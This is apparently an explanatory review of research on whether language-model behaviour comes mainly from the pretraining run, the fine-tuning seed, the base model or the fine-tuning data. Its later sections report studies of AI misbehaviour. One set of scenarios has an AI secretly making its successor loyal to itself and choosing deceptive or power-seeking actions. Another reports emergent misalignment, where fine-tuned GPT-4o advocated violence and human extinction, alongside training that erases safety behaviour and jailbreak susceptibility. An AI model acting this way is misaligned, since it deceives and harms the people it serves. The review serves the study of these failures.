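Averaging over questions removes the influence of the seed only if the seed affects different questions independently. If the seed also determines how far a model relies on a shortcut, it changes thousands of answers in the same direction, and the average keeps that change. This seems to happen on HANS, where McCoy and colleagues' models varied widely even though they all came from one BERT checkpoint.

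### Underspecified shortcuts

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had already run a smaller version of the nested experiment, on a larger model, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, five times on the same text and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times per task.

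The 100 MNLI models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on test sentences from the same genres as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues then tested them on HANS and on stress tests that add spelling mistakes, irrelevant phrases and other disturbances. They also measured how strongly the models' associations between gender and occupation correlated with American employment statistics in two other tasks, judging how similar two sentences are and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 for sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 for pronouns.

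Applying the formula above to their F statistics, with $n = 20$, gives an estimate of the run's share for each measure:

| What the score measures | F | Run's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, ordinary accuracy | 49.0 | 71% |
| MNLI with spelling mistakes, familiar genres | 25.1 | 55% |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 20.2 | 49% |
| Gender association in sentence similarity | 9.7 | 30% |
| Gender association in pronoun resolution | 7.9 | 26% |
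| HANS | 5.0 | 16% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 1.7 | 3% |

D'Amour and colleagues describe most of these F statistics as quite large, and the values are good evidence that the pretraining run matters. But F grows with the number of fine-tunings per run, so a value of 20 here means that the pretraining run and the fine-tuning seed contribute about equally to the variance. The seed accounts for more than half of the variance on 11 of the 12 stress tests, counting HANS.

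These shares are rough because there were only five pretraining runs. If the effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for HANS extends from about 3% to 67%, and D'Amour and colleagues think it unlikely that their data meet the assumptions such calculations require. The MultiBERTs include 25 pretraining runs, which gives a firmer estimate of how much runs differ, but each was fine-tuned only five times, so the estimate of how much seeds differ within any one run is less firm.

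Models that did well on one stress test did not reliably do well on the others. Across the 100 models, accuracy on HANS was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the other stress tests, and most pairs of stress tests were only weakly correlated. Ordinary MNLI accuracy was also a poor predictor of stress-test accuracy. Its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07, though it reached about 0.4 for the spelling tests. A developer who picks the best of several runs on one measure therefore can't assume that run will also be best on another.

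### Gender bias across runs

Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias in pronoun resolution, where the pretraining run had a much larger effect. They scored each model's bias as the correlation between its gender associations for 60 occupations and the actual proportion of women in those occupations. A score of zero would mean the two were unrelated. All 25 runs had similar accuracy, about 63%, but their bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

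They trained five pronoun classifiers on each run. The average scores of the runs had a spread of 0.11 around a mean of 0.45. When they ignored the runs and drew random groups of five classifiers from the whole collection, the group averages had a spread of only 0.05. If these spreads are standard deviations, then

$$\sigma_r^2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\sigma_s^2 = 0.0121, \qquad \tfrac{1}{5}\big(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_s^2\big) = 0.0025.$$

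Solving these gives a run variance of 0.0120 and a seed variance of 0.0005, so the run's share is about 96%. Because the published figures have only two decimals, the true share could be as low as two thirds.

The training method probably explains much of the contrast with the 26% for BERT-large. Sellam and colleagues froze BERT and trained only a small classifier on top of it, so the seed could not change anything inside the pretrained network. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their checkpoints for the same kind of task. The two experiments also differ in model size and number of runs, so freezing may not be the only reason. But the seed's share must depend partly on how much of the network can change during training, so no single percentage can hold for fine-tuning in general.

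Pretraining runs differ enough to mislead someone testing a treatment for bias. Sellam and colleagues continued the pretraining of every checkpoint on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped, which lowered the bias score by 0.162 on average. But two of their untreated runs differed by 0.203, with average scores of 0.368 and 0.571 across 25 classifiers each. Someone who compared one treated run with one untreated run could easily conclude that the treatment had made the bias worse.

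Base models already differ in this way before fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues tested their five BERT-large checkpoints on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes that combines a score for choosing sensible completions with a score for avoiding stereotyped ones. The five combined scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

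### When pretraining stops

Two checkpoints from one pretraining run can also differ in gender bias. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) tested checkpoints saved during the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa by having each fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", for 923 professions. The bias score is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".

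The checkpoints all came from the second half of pretraining, after RoBERTa's loss had levelled off, but the score for each profession still varied between them. In RoBERTa, the standard deviation of a profession's score across these checkpoints ranged from 21% to 95% of its average, depending on the profession. Scores were no steadier for professions that appeared more often in the training text than for rare ones.

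Tang and Jiang then averaged the late checkpoints within each of five BERT runs and compared the runs. The scores for the 923 professions had a correlation of about 0.60 between runs. If the scores vary by the same amount in each run, about 60% of the variation between professions is shared by two runs and about 40% is specific to each. The shared part could come from the training text, the architecture or the wording of the test sentence.

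Tang and Jiang point out that a score based on one short sentence may not predict how a model treats people in a real application. Their results still show that the run effect is specific to the saved checkpoint. If developers had stopped the same run 100,000 steps earlier, every model fine-tuned from it could have had a different set of biases.

### Fairness and the fine-tuning seed

The seed alone can also change how fairly a model treats different groups. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned more than a dozen language models to detect toxic comments. They measured two gaps between texts that mention a subject such as religion and texts that don't: the difference in the share of toxic texts correctly flagged, and the difference in the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged. Their unfairness score, called equalized odds, is the larger gap.

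The clearest example was DeBERTa-large, a model with 400 million weights, on a set of posts from Twitter and similar sites. Across fine-tuning seeds, its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its unfairness score for religion ranged from 0.11, among the best in the study, to 0.30, among the worst. On a much larger set of comments on news articles, the unfairness scores varied by up to 0.05.

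Baldini and colleagues used one pretrained checkpoint for each kind of model, so their results show how much behaviour varies with the seed, but not how that compares with the variation between pretraining runs. Fairness scores would also vary more than accuracy simply because they depend on smaller groups of test examples. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this with ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in the random starting weights of their fine-tuning layers. Accuracy varied more between classifiers for some skin types than it did overall. The researchers then shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images to estimate how much variation to expect by chance. The actual variation was clearly larger than this estimate for only one of the four skin types they report, so small group sizes probably explain much of the variation in the other three.

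### A grid of 278 small models

All these experiments used models from 2021 or earlier. A more recent one has far more pretraining runs, though its models are tiny. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained a six-layer language model 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, so the models had to learn the geography from the statements. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities.

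In each fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Differences in pretraining loss explained only 17% of the variance in accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary test questions, with all four cities from one group, was no better a predictor, because most models that failed the mixed test did well on those questions.

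To separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the runs 14 times each. For good and bad runs, the seed made much less difference than the choice of run. Only middling runs were sensitive to the seed, so the simple model, which assumes the same seed variance for every run, is only an approximation. Seven runs are also too few to estimate reliably the share of the variance due to the run. They included at least one of the three very best of the 278 runs, and extreme runs make the run variance look larger than it is.

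Yang and Park traced the run effect to the internal map of the cities that a model forms during pretraining. They trained two models from poor runs to match the internal activations of a model from one of the best runs, using only ordinary pretraining text. They continued to match the activations during fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose to 28% and 27%. Training the poor models to copy the good model's output probabilities made their answers on the pretraining text more like the good model's, but their accuracy stayed at about 7%.

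Across the 278 runs, models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to generalize better (correlation −0.40). Yang and Park think that a model with a good map can learn the new task with little change, while a model with a poor map fits the training examples by distorting the map. In this experiment, at least, a small change in weights was partly a sign that the base model already had what the task required.

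The task favours a strong effect of the pretraining run, because success depends on whether pretraining happened to place both groups of cities on one map. Fine-tuning a chatbot to be polite may depend much less on anything that varies between runs. But Yang and Park found differences between runs in a more realistic setting, with ten pretraining runs each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. Matching the weakest small model's activations to those of a strong run raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%.

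### Larger language models

Larger models differ more between runs on some measures than on others. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs of Pythia, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that training was highly consistent across runs, apart from some outlying ones. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that among models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly over eight seeds, even when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity was relatively stable, so models with similar losses can still differ on particular abilities.

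Neither result shows how much of the variation survives fine-tuning. Measuring that requires fine-tuning the model from each pretraining run several times, with different seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds, and notes that researchers rarely compare several for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive.

### A run is more than its seed

In most of these experiments, a pretraining seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. The run effect can't be divided between the two in Yang and Park's models, because how well a run did depended on the particular combination. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original performance predicted neither how well its starting weights would do with other data orders nor how well its data order would do with other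 starting weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo's rerun of Pythia-160M suggested that even the same combination may not be enough. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models sharing a pretraining run fail on more similar inputs than models from different runs of the same recipe. It also found that repeating a run from its own seed restores little of that similarity.

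## Do models take after their pretrained base or their fine-tuning data?

The nested experiments kept the fine-tuning data fixed, so they can't show whether a new dataset would change a model's behaviour more than a new base would. To compare the two, one can fine-tune each of two base models on each of two datasets. If behaviour comes mainly from the base, models that share a base should be more alike than models that share a dataset, and the reverse should hold if it comes mainly from the data.

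Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky ran this comparison in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two fine-tuning datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 is a curated set of conversations, and Flan turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single instructions with answers. Developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues repeated those pairings and added the two swapped ones, fine-tuning each pairing with three seeds to make 12 models.

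### Thirty-two cognitive biases

The study scored each model on 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. In one test, the model plays a quality manager who must decide what share of the testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The control version asks only for the share. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

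If $a_1$ is the answer to the control version and $a_2$ the answer to the treatment version, the score in its simplified form is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)},$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes a human-like bias positive. For this example $k$ is −1. A model that answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it scores 20/70, or 0.29. A score of zero means that the anchor made no difference.

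Each model then has a list of 32 scores, and one can measure the distance between any two lists. To test a grouping of the models, Itzhak and colleagues calculated its silhouette score. Let $a$ be a model's average distance to the others in its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score for the grouping is the average over all the models. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap completely. They also repeated the calculation with longer lists that gave each scenario its own score, and applied it to six models that other developers had made by fine-tuning Llama-2 and Mistral on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations.

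| Models and scores | Grouped by base | Grouped by instruction data | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2 and Mistral, one score per scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base gave the higher score every time, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

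### How strong is the pattern?

The ranking is consistent, but all these scores are low. A common rule of thumb is that a silhouette score below 0.25 means the data have no substantial clusters. In the first row, models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, so sharing a base brought models only 11% closer. Sharing instruction data brought them 4% closer.

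Some biases clearly followed the base and others the data. These are averages over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depended almost entirely on the pretrained base. This effect is a change of judgement when only the wording changes, as when "90% survival" sounds better than "10% mortality". Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the instruction data.

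The published scores can also be used to split the variance among the 12 models. Summed over all 32 biases, about 20% of it lies between the two bases, 13% between the two datasets, 11% in particular combinations of base and data, and the other 56% between seeds. With so few models, seed noise alone would put about 7% into each of the first three parts. Allowing for that noise, the base mattered roughly twice as much as the data, but less than the fine-tuning seed. For example, three OLMo models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, although their scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, were almost identical.

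Itzhak and colleagues averaged the scores across the three seeds to reduce this noise and compared the results with the original fine-tuned models. The 32 averaged scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the original OLMo model's scores and 0.59 with the original T5 model's. The models in each comparison shared both a base and instruction data, so these correlations show how well the experiment reproduced the originals, not how much a model keeps from its base. Even with both matched, the averages explain only 24% of the variance in the original scores for OLMo and 35% for T5.

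### What differs between two bases

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text as well as in their weights, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. It also includes only one pretraining run of each, so a trait shared by all the OLMo models might disappear if someone repeated OLMo's pretraining.

The fine-tuning method probably made the base look more influential. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained with LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They used high-rank LoRA and checked that fine-tuning still produced at least 85% of the original improvement on MMLU, but a model can match the original's general knowledge without matching its biases. The Llama-2 and Mistral models are a useful check because their developers had trained all the weights. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of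 three, so even a perfect division by base would occur by chance one time in ten. That comparison therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level.

The result also depends on which bases and datasets one compares. Tulu-2 and Flan both teach a model to follow ordinary instructions, and neither is meant to change its judgement. If two datasets had opposite aims, the choice between them could easily matter more than the choice between two similar bases.

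The models sometimes inherited tendencies that their bases barely showed. One test measured whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The swapped models moved in the same directions, with OLMo scoring −0.23 when fine-tuned on Flan and T5 scoring 0.08 when fine-tuned on Tulu-2, though the T5 score is small enough to be noise. For this bias, at least, the base seems to have determined how the model responded to fine-tuning.

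### Changing only the pretraining text

A cleaner experiment keeps the architecture and fine-tuning fixed and changes part of the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied the material about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

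The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful option. The synthetic documents had covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second:

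| What the model read about AI | Questions matched by documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and stories of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They used supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI.

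The ranking of the base models did not fully predict their ranking after post-training. The model pretrained on text about harmful AI was the worst before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

In one variant, the researchers took the finished base model, which had been trained on ordinary text, and trained it on another 1 billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. These tokens were less than 0.2% of its total training. After post-training, it chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The late variant shared almost all of its training with the ordinary model but behaved much like a model from another pretraining run, so for this disposition the text mattered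 more than the shared weights.

Tice and colleagues did only one pretraining run per condition because of the cost, and their error bars cover only variation from different wordings of the questions. Ordinary differences between runs could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, but they are less likely to explain the fall to 9%, which also appeared on questions with no matching documents. The test of persistence was fairly mild, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use.

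*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text about a desired character from the start of pretraining. The resulting base model scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of values, against 49.3% without the text, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning designed to bring out that character. In the belief test on OLMo and T5, too, a difference in pretraining had little visible effect until further training.

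Some of the internal structure behind a model's character also survives post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to four character traits. In OLMo-3 these directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still largely worked as steering vectors in the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits, mainly during preference optimization.

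### The same reward for different bases

The opposite experiment keeps the fine-tuning signal fixed and changes the base. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Normally a correct answer earns the 1. The researchers replaced this rule with worse and worse ones, and measured the gain on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the gains were:

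| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so any improvement must have come from the model. The same false rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues tested ten models and found that those in the same family mostly responded alike, even Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, which can't share a checkpoint because they differ in size. They conjecture that the likeness comes from similar pretraining data.

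A random reward can still have a systematic effect because of a safeguard in the training algorithm. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let $A$ be positive if the answer earned more than the average reward and negative if it earned less. The algorithm maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Once $\rho$ is above $1+\varepsilon$, the formula blocks any further push upwards but still allows pushes downwards. Below $1-\varepsilon$ it does the reverse. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token with a probability of 0.9. Its probability can't exceed 1, so $\rho$ never gets above 1.11 and never reaches the upper limit. It can fall below the lower limit, where only upward pushes remain. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier.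 In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this clipping bias strengthens habits the model already had.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is to reason by writing Python code, although the model can't run it. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised that share to about 90%. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this increase would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 points. More than half of the 21.4-point gain must have come from something else.

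Researchers disagree about why training with false rewards can raise Qwen's math scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence that the model had memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a newer benchmark that Qwen couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training problems that are probably absent from Qwen's pretraining data, and argues that false rewards can help even without memorization. Shao and colleagues also found that an irrelevant prompt could sometimes give the model a high score before the reward training.

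False rewards also help some models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. The same study trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. This is better evidence for the role of the starting weights than a comparison of Qwen with Llama, because in ordinary reinforcement learning each model trains on its own answers, so the data differ too.

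Correct rewards may also work partly by making existing abilities more reliable. Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a problem with $p = 0.05$ looks almost hopeless on one attempt but has a 92% chance of a success in 50. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised the success rate for a few attempts, but that base models could solve a wider range of problems when they had many. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that this training changed the final outputs rather than the way the model internally represents errors in arithmetic.

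A fine-tuned model can also take after its base when the training signal contains real information about what people want. Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, are language models fine-tuned on people's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on the same preferences, then used the resulting reward models to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The two kinds of reward model gave different weight to agency (values such as achievement) and communion (values such as love). More preference data reduced this difference, so how much a model inherits from its base depends partly on the amount of fine-tuning. The source of the data had little effect, and in some models a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences.

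### Moving every base in the same direction

Post-training also has effects common to many bases. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and tested how well language models predicted each person's responses. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. A probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

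In almost every comparison within the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version did. The gap appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest for language and reasoning. Post-trained models often give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues found that this couldn't fully explain the gap. The models' most likely answers matched people's responses less often after post-training, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only become more certain of the same answers.

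The average effects were small. The loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in reasoning and 0.07 for adding vision, and by a common convention even 0.2 is small. But the loss grew over four generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found a related change in models that stand in for human annotators. Post-training made their answers less varied and increased their systematic error, though the paper calls this soft evidence.

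These findings are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues. If two bases score 0.5 and 0.1 on some bias, and post-training lowers both scores by 0.1, both finished models are less biased than their bases, but the gap between them is still 0.4. A model can therefore move away from its base and still be more like other models from that base than like models from another.

Whether post-training makes a model more or less human-like depends on the fine-tuning data. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses in experiments it had not trained on better than its base did, by 0.28 standard deviations. This gain was larger than any of the average losses from post-training.

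### The same numbers from different bases

Models can also come to resemble each other without sharing any weights. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) asked models for random choices, such as a digit or the roll of a die. It tested OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 (a set of models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B) at each stage from the base to the finished assistant. It began the model's reply in 100 ways, such as "I choose:" or "Final answer:", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

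In the base models, the answers depended strongly on the opening, so one opening might favour 7 and another 1. After supervised fine-tuning, all the openings gave nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched one the base model had already produced for a particular opening. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning then mostly made the same favoured numbers even more likely.

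Samanta and colleagues call this process "randomness crystallization". They call the matching base distribution a "seed", after the small crystal around which a larger one grows. Their seed is a set of probabilities for possible answers and is unrelated to the fine-tuning seed.

To find the matching distribution, they looked for the one among the base's 100 that was closest on average to the fine-tuned model's distributions. If $s$ is that distribution and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, they then calculated

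$$r = \frac{\max_{x\,\in\,\text{fine-tuned}} D(s,x)}{\max_{x\,\in\,\text{base}} D(s,x)}.$$

A low ratio means that every fine-tuned distribution is close to $s$, while some of the base model's distributions are far from it. The ratio, averaged over 15 tasks, fell sharply after supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers then searched one family's base model for distributions that matched the other family's fine-tuned model, and found some. The other family's later training stages concentrated probability on the same numbers. OLMo 2 and Llama-3.1 come from separate pretraining runs, so a shared checkpoint can't explain this. Both were trained on large amounts of text by people, who favour certain numbers when trying to choose at random, and similar text could give both models similar preferences.

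Fine-tuning data could also explain why the models favour the same numbers. Samanta and colleagues describe the two training pipelines as completely independent, but the Allen Institute for AI developed both and adapted its Tulu 3 recipe to fine-tune OLMo 2. To separate the two explanations, one could fine-tune both bases on unrelated data and check whether they still favour the same numbers.

The match is also weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the researchers chose the closest of 100 candidates after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers. With that many varied distributions, one may be fairly close by chance, especially when there are only six or ten possible answers. For random integers from 1 to 500, the later stages didn't concentrate probability on the favoured numbers as expected. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether anyone could identify the right distribution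 in a base model before fine-tuning.

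## How can fine-tuning change behaviour sharply without leaving the basin?

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can share a basin and still behave differently, because a basin depends only on the loss on one dataset. A change to the weights can greatly change a disposition while barely affecting that loss. A shared basin therefore doesn't imply that the checkpoint fixes most of the models' behaviour.

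Suppose fine-tuning moves a model a distance $t$ in some direction, and this raises the loss on ordinary text by $\tfrac12\cdot 0.001\,t^2$. Suppose also that the log-odds of a trait (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model shows it to the chance that it doesn't) are $-2+1.5t$.

| Distance $t$ | Rise in loss | Chance of showing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 38% |
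| 2 | 0.0020 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 92% |

The loss is convex along this line, so there is no barrier between the first model and the last. The two models share a basin, although one rarely shows the trait and the other nearly always does. Their average, at $t = 1.5$, shows it 56% of the time.

Directions that change a trait much more than they change the loss are probably common. Training leaves a model near the bottom of a valley, where the slope of the loss is almost zero, so a small step in the weights changes the loss only in proportion to the square of the step's length. The log-odds of a trait are usually not at a minimum or maximum there, so they change in proportion to the length itself.

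Ordinary text also has few points where any particular trait could appear. Suppose the trait appears at 12% of those points. A model that gives it a probability of 92% has a loss about 1.9 nats higher there than a model that gives it 12%. If those points make up one in 425 of all predictions, the average loss rises by only 0.0045 nats.

Real models have directions like this. Subtracting a task vector made GPT-2 much less toxic with only a small increase in perplexity, and a few steps of training on harmful requests destroyed Qwen's safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact.

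Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two models means they use different features. This doesn't support the argument, which needs the converse, that any difference in disposition creates a barrier. The two models in the table are a counterexample to that converse.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much sharper change in behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence for making quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

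Fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They then asked 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect answers in every area caused broad misalignment, generally more than insecure code did, while correct answers in the same areas caused none. They ran three seeds for each dataset, and the broad misalignment was not limited to one seed.

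GPT-4o had been post-trained as well as pretrained before these experiments. The training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem essential to the misalignment, since a version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the starting model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open assistants on the same 13 datasets with one procedure. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its score was

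$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The table gives the average over behaviours and datasets, with the accompanying changes in ability and in the share of coherent answers:

| Starting model | Misalignment score | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
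| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Model size doesn't explain the ranking. Qwen3.8-27B's result in the last row may be due to the fine-tuning method, which could adjust attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers because of its unusual architecture. Ministral's score may be high partly because the model lost some ability.

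The choice of questions also matters, because a model can look unchanged on a short test and still have acquired a new disposition. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above.

Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. Scores can vary noticeably even when the same model is tested twice. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026), one fine-tuned Llama model answered the same 115 non-programming questions twice, and 72 answers contained code the first time and 83 the second.

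### Do misaligned models stay in the basin?

None of these studies measured a barrier, so the evidence that misaligned models stay in their starting model's basin is indirect. Scores on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following changed by less than two points for six of the eight models, and light fine-tuning usually moves the weights very little. But the share of coherent answers fell by at least 11 points for six models, so their loss on ordinary text may have risen. Benchmark scores can stay level even when that loss rises.

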